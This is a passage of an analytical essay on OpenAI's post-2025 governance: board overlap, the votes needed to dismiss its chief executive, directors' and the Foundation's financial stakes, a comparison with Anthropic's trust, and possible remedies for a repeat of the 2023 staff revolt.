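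The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove all of the Group's directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions Attorney General Jennings secured. The most important requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model.

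Critics of the original plan disagree about how much these conditions achieved. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result "a substantial improvement" on that plan, mainly because of the mission-only rule. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* argues that the charity's control is still weaker than before, when, in theory, profit pressure did not affect any decision. Both assessments can be right, because the first compares the outcome with OpenAI's original plan and the second compares it with the previous structure.

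If the events of 2023 happened again, much would depend on whether firing a chief executive counts as a question of safety and security. The old board said Altman had not been candid, and its announcement did not mention safety. If directors gave the same reason today, shareholders might argue that the mission-only rule did not apply and that the board should have considered the share price. Directors would do better to connect their reasons to safety explicitly, if they honestly could, and this might also give the staff a more convincing explanation.

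The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI states that the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the charity, its mission and the public it serves. During the crisis, a lawyer gave Toner a legal warning and told her to resign. A director who received the same warning now could cite that clause. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board and have a second set of duties there. OpenAI has to train them every year on how to handle both.

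### Who could dismiss Altman now

By October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, and nine of them, including Altman, were also on the Group's board. The other two were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The Foundation said Christiano would attend the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Adam D'Angelo was the only director left of the four who had voted to fire Altman.

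Under ordinary company law, the Group's board can dismiss its chief executive. The Foundation could get the same result by replacing Group directors who refused to act. If both boards decide by simple majority and have no other members, dismissal would need five of the nine votes on the Group's board, and replacing directors would need six of the 11 on the Foundation's. If Kolter and Christiano voted to replace directors, they would need four of the directors who sit on both boards to join them.

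The Foundation's separate power therefore makes a difference only when exactly four of the nine shared directors want to remove the chief executive. If five or more do, the Group's board can act alone, and if three or fewer do, neither board has the votes. Before Christiano joined, the separate power made no difference, because Kolter would have needed five shared directors to reach a majority of the Foundation's ten-member board.

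OpenAI says on its *Our structure* page that the shared board membership avoids "fragmented governance". *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company's behaviour since the restructuring, calls it a structural conflict of interest. The vote counts support the campaign's view, because a second board with nearly the same members provides little check on the first.

OpenAI may also have met one of California's conditions only loosely. The condition required that, within a year, at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI itself described this as a second director moving from both boards to the Foundation's alone. Instead, it recruited Christiano from outside about seven weeks before the deadline, and the directors who sat on both boards stayed on both. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement, and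 Delaware's version clearly allows it, since it requires only two directors who are not on the Group's board.

### What the directors own

Under the California agreement, most of the Group's directors must be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, and they must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The board decides which of its members meet this test. The agreement does not ban directors from owning OpenAI stock, nor does it repeat the 2019 rule that only directors without a stake could vote on conflicts between investors and the mission. However, the new test covers more kinds of interest than the 2019 rule did.

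It is unclear whether any of the outside directors own OpenAI stock, or what OpenAI pays them. The OpenAI charity's tax return for 2024 shows only $14,076 for salaries and benefits, so any substantial pay would have come from elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2024) reported that the previous year's return listed pay of $76,001 for Altman and $322,201 for Ilya Sutskever, but left out equity. Sutskever had a stake worth $4 billion that year, so his salary was a tiny part of his financial interests.

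Altman still has no direct stake in OpenAI and now regards this as a mistake. In an interview published in October 2026, he called it a "big trust-destroying thing" (Dina 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). In his experience, people found it strange that he had turned down the money, although the usual argument for leaders without a financial stake is that people trust them more.

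A rule about OpenAI equity also does not cover stakes in companies that trade with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* says that Altman holds more than $2 billion of stakes in roughly nine such companies. It also says that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo, whom OpenAI lists as an independent director, all owned equity in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. The website is written to show that OpenAI is breaking its promises, and owning these stakes does not prove that anyone acted on them. But a new chief executive might choose different suppliers, so a director who owns part of a supplier but no OpenAI stock could still gain or lose money from a chief executive's dismissal.

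### The charity's own financial interest

The restructuring also changed what the charity stands to gain. The table shows who owned the Group when the restructuring closed and what each stake was worth at the $500 billion valuation from that month's employee share sale.

| Holder | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
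| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

No later breakdown of all holders seems to be public, and OpenAI does not separate employees from investors in the last row. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The charity began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it had $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Under the old structure, the charity's share of any profits above the cap was a distant prospect. The value of its holdings now rises and falls with the share price.

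If OpenAI's share price fell by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its equity, more than 300 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. The Foundation plans to spend its money on causes such as disease research and reducing the harms of AI, so a director with no personal stake could want to protect the share price for purely charitable reasons. If the staff threatened to leave again, the directors would have to consider losing most of the charity's money as well as being left with an empty company, which makes such a threat more powerful than it was in 2023.

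This might still be good for the mission overall, because a charity with more money can do more. The Foundation could also reduce the conflict by gradually selling shares and investing the money elsewhere. But that would shrink its stake in the company it is supposed to control, and large sales could push down the share price.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity owns it. It set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some directors, and Anthropic designed this right to grow in stages to cover a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five trustees.

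OpenAI in 2023 relied on directors without stakes in the company. Anthropic instead requires the trustees who choose many of its directors to have no stake, while the directors themselves can be large shareholders. Two of the directors are its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, who are siblings and co-founders. The trustees could remove the chief executive only by electing directors willing to do it.

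Trustees have some advantages over OpenAI's old directors in a crisis. They don't sit on the board, so staff and investors have less direct contact with them, and they could replace a director who gave in too easily. But they are less involved in the company's daily work, which could make it harder to predict how the staff would react.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic describes as a safeguard in case the design proves flawed. If employees' shares carry votes, employees who wanted their chief executive back could help form that supermajority as well as threaten to leave.

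Anthropic's employees have a lot of money at stake. The company reportedly offered to buy back some of their shares in 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion and arranged another sale in early 2026 at about $350 billion. A holding worth $1 million in the first sale would have been worth about $5.7 million in the second, before any dilution. By comparison, the price of OpenAI's units had roughly tripled before the 2023 crisis.

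Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began, so no dismissal has tested the trust. The trustees do not appear to have published a plan for a mass resignation. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, so either could plausibly offer jobs to Anthropic's staff, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's.

### Changing the stakes of the staff

The rules so far mostly govern directors and trustees, but the employee letter's power came from the staff who signed it. Several arrangements would change what employees stand to gain or lose from a dismissal, or give them another way to object.

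#### Capped gains

OpenAI adopted a cap on returns in 2019 and dropped it in 2025. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes Altman's announcement of a simpler structure in which "everyone has stock". He wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. The main drawback of a cap is that investors and recruits may go to a competitor without one.

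The 2023 cap was too high to affect the staff, but a lower one could have reduced how much they stood to lose. The hypothetical employee's units were worth $1 million at the spring price and $2.97 million in the tender offer. A cap at twice the spring value would have limited them to $2 million, so a return to the spring price would have cost the employee $1 million instead of $1.97 million.

However, if OpenAI had collapsed, the employee would still have lost $2 million. A cap reduces what people can hope to gain but does little to ease the fear of losing what they already have, and most of the signatories who testified said they feared a collapse. A cap of this kind would probably have weakened the letter slightly and made OpenAI much less attractive to work for.

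#### Pledges to give equity away

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The company has also matched employees' donations of shares. This approach is easier on the company than a cap on stakes, because people choose whether to give and the company can still offer recruits the full amount.

If the same OpenAI employee had pledged 80 percent to charity, a fall to the spring price would have cost the employee about $394,000 and the charities the other $1.58 million. An employee who cared about those charities might have wanted Altman back almost as much as before, and might have felt better about signing because the motive was less selfish.

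Pledges might matter more for the people who organise a revolt, since they tend to have the largest holdings and the most influence over whether others join. But someone who pledges to give away 80 percent of $100 million still keeps $20 million, and can break the pledge if it is not legally binding. Pledges alone probably would not have stopped the letter.

#### Sales that go ahead whoever is in charge

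The most direct remedy for the tender offer would have been a contract requiring Thrive to buy the units at the agreed price even if the board replaced Altman. There seems to be no public example of an AI company adopting such a term. An investor would probably accept it only at a lower price, since the investor would bear the risk of a crisis. At a 10 percent discount, the employee with $2.97 million of units would have received about $300,000 less.

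A company can also buy the units itself, as OpenAI did in August 2026, but its managers then control the payment. OpenAI could hardly have afforded such a purchase in 2023. The Information's figures for the tender offer imply annualised revenue of around $1.3 billion, and spending $1 billion on units would have used about three quarters of that.

A stock market listing would go further, because employees could usually sell to anyone, whoever was chief executive. OpenAI is in no hurry to list. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman wanted to put AI safety first. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that a 2027 listing was under consideration when two bank chiefs joined both boards in July. A listing also has drawbacks for the mission, because the share price would react to a dismissal within minutes and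 every employee could watch it. Altman says the mission would come first even if the price fell a lot, but that promise is easy to make before there are public shareholders.

A guaranteed sale would have changed more in November 2023 than a cap or a pledge. Thrive could not have tied the employees' money to Altman's return, and people with a few million dollars of vested units could have expected their cash in December whether or not he came back. The board might have gained some time. But most of the staff's equity was outside the tender offer, and its value would still have depended on OpenAI's survival. The guarantee also would not have changed employees' loyalty to Altman, their anger at the board or Microsoft's job offer. They would probably still have sent the letter, perhaps with fewer signatures or a day or two later.

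#### A seat for the staff

The research on Finland suggests that worker representation does companies little harm in normal times. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a director elected by the staff. OpenAI could have one under California's conditions, which require only a majority of the Group's directors to be independent. Altman is now the only employee on either of OpenAI's boards. In 2023 Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, so the board had more members who could tell it what the staff thought.

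Having employees on the board did not help much in November 2023, since Sutskever misjudged how his own colleagues would react. A director elected by employees would have had more reason to find out their views, and could have told them that the case against Altman was serious. That director might also have warned Altman, which Sutskever feared.

An elected director would probably own equity and answer to people who owned even more of it, which would conflict with the idea of a disinterested board. Such a director could have led the board to dismiss Altman more slowly and with a better explanation, or not to dismiss him at all. Of the remedies that concern staff, this one's effect is the hardest to predict, because it would have changed the board's decision as well as the response to it.

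#### Enforcement from outside

The attorneys general have partly provided the government regulation that Toner and McCauley called for. Under the California agreement, members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the Group's senior managers must be available every quarter. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The burden on OpenAI is mostly time and legal fees, including the state's reasonable costs for reviewing certain major changes. The state needs enough expert staff to notice problems.

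The strongest protection is a rule that the Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the Group, a change to its mission or the loss of the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The 2023 crisis lasted five days. If employees now threatened to leave unless the charity gave up control, the directors could truthfully say that they had to wait three weeks, and the state's attorney general would have time to object.

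In 2023 the staff asked for different directors and the return of the chief executive, not for the charity to give up control. California's list of changes that require notice includes neither demand. Delaware's condition is broader. OpenAI must warn Attorney General Jennings of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover replacing most of a board. Even then, a state could delay the new appointments or challenge them in court, but it could not make 770 employees keep working in the meantime.
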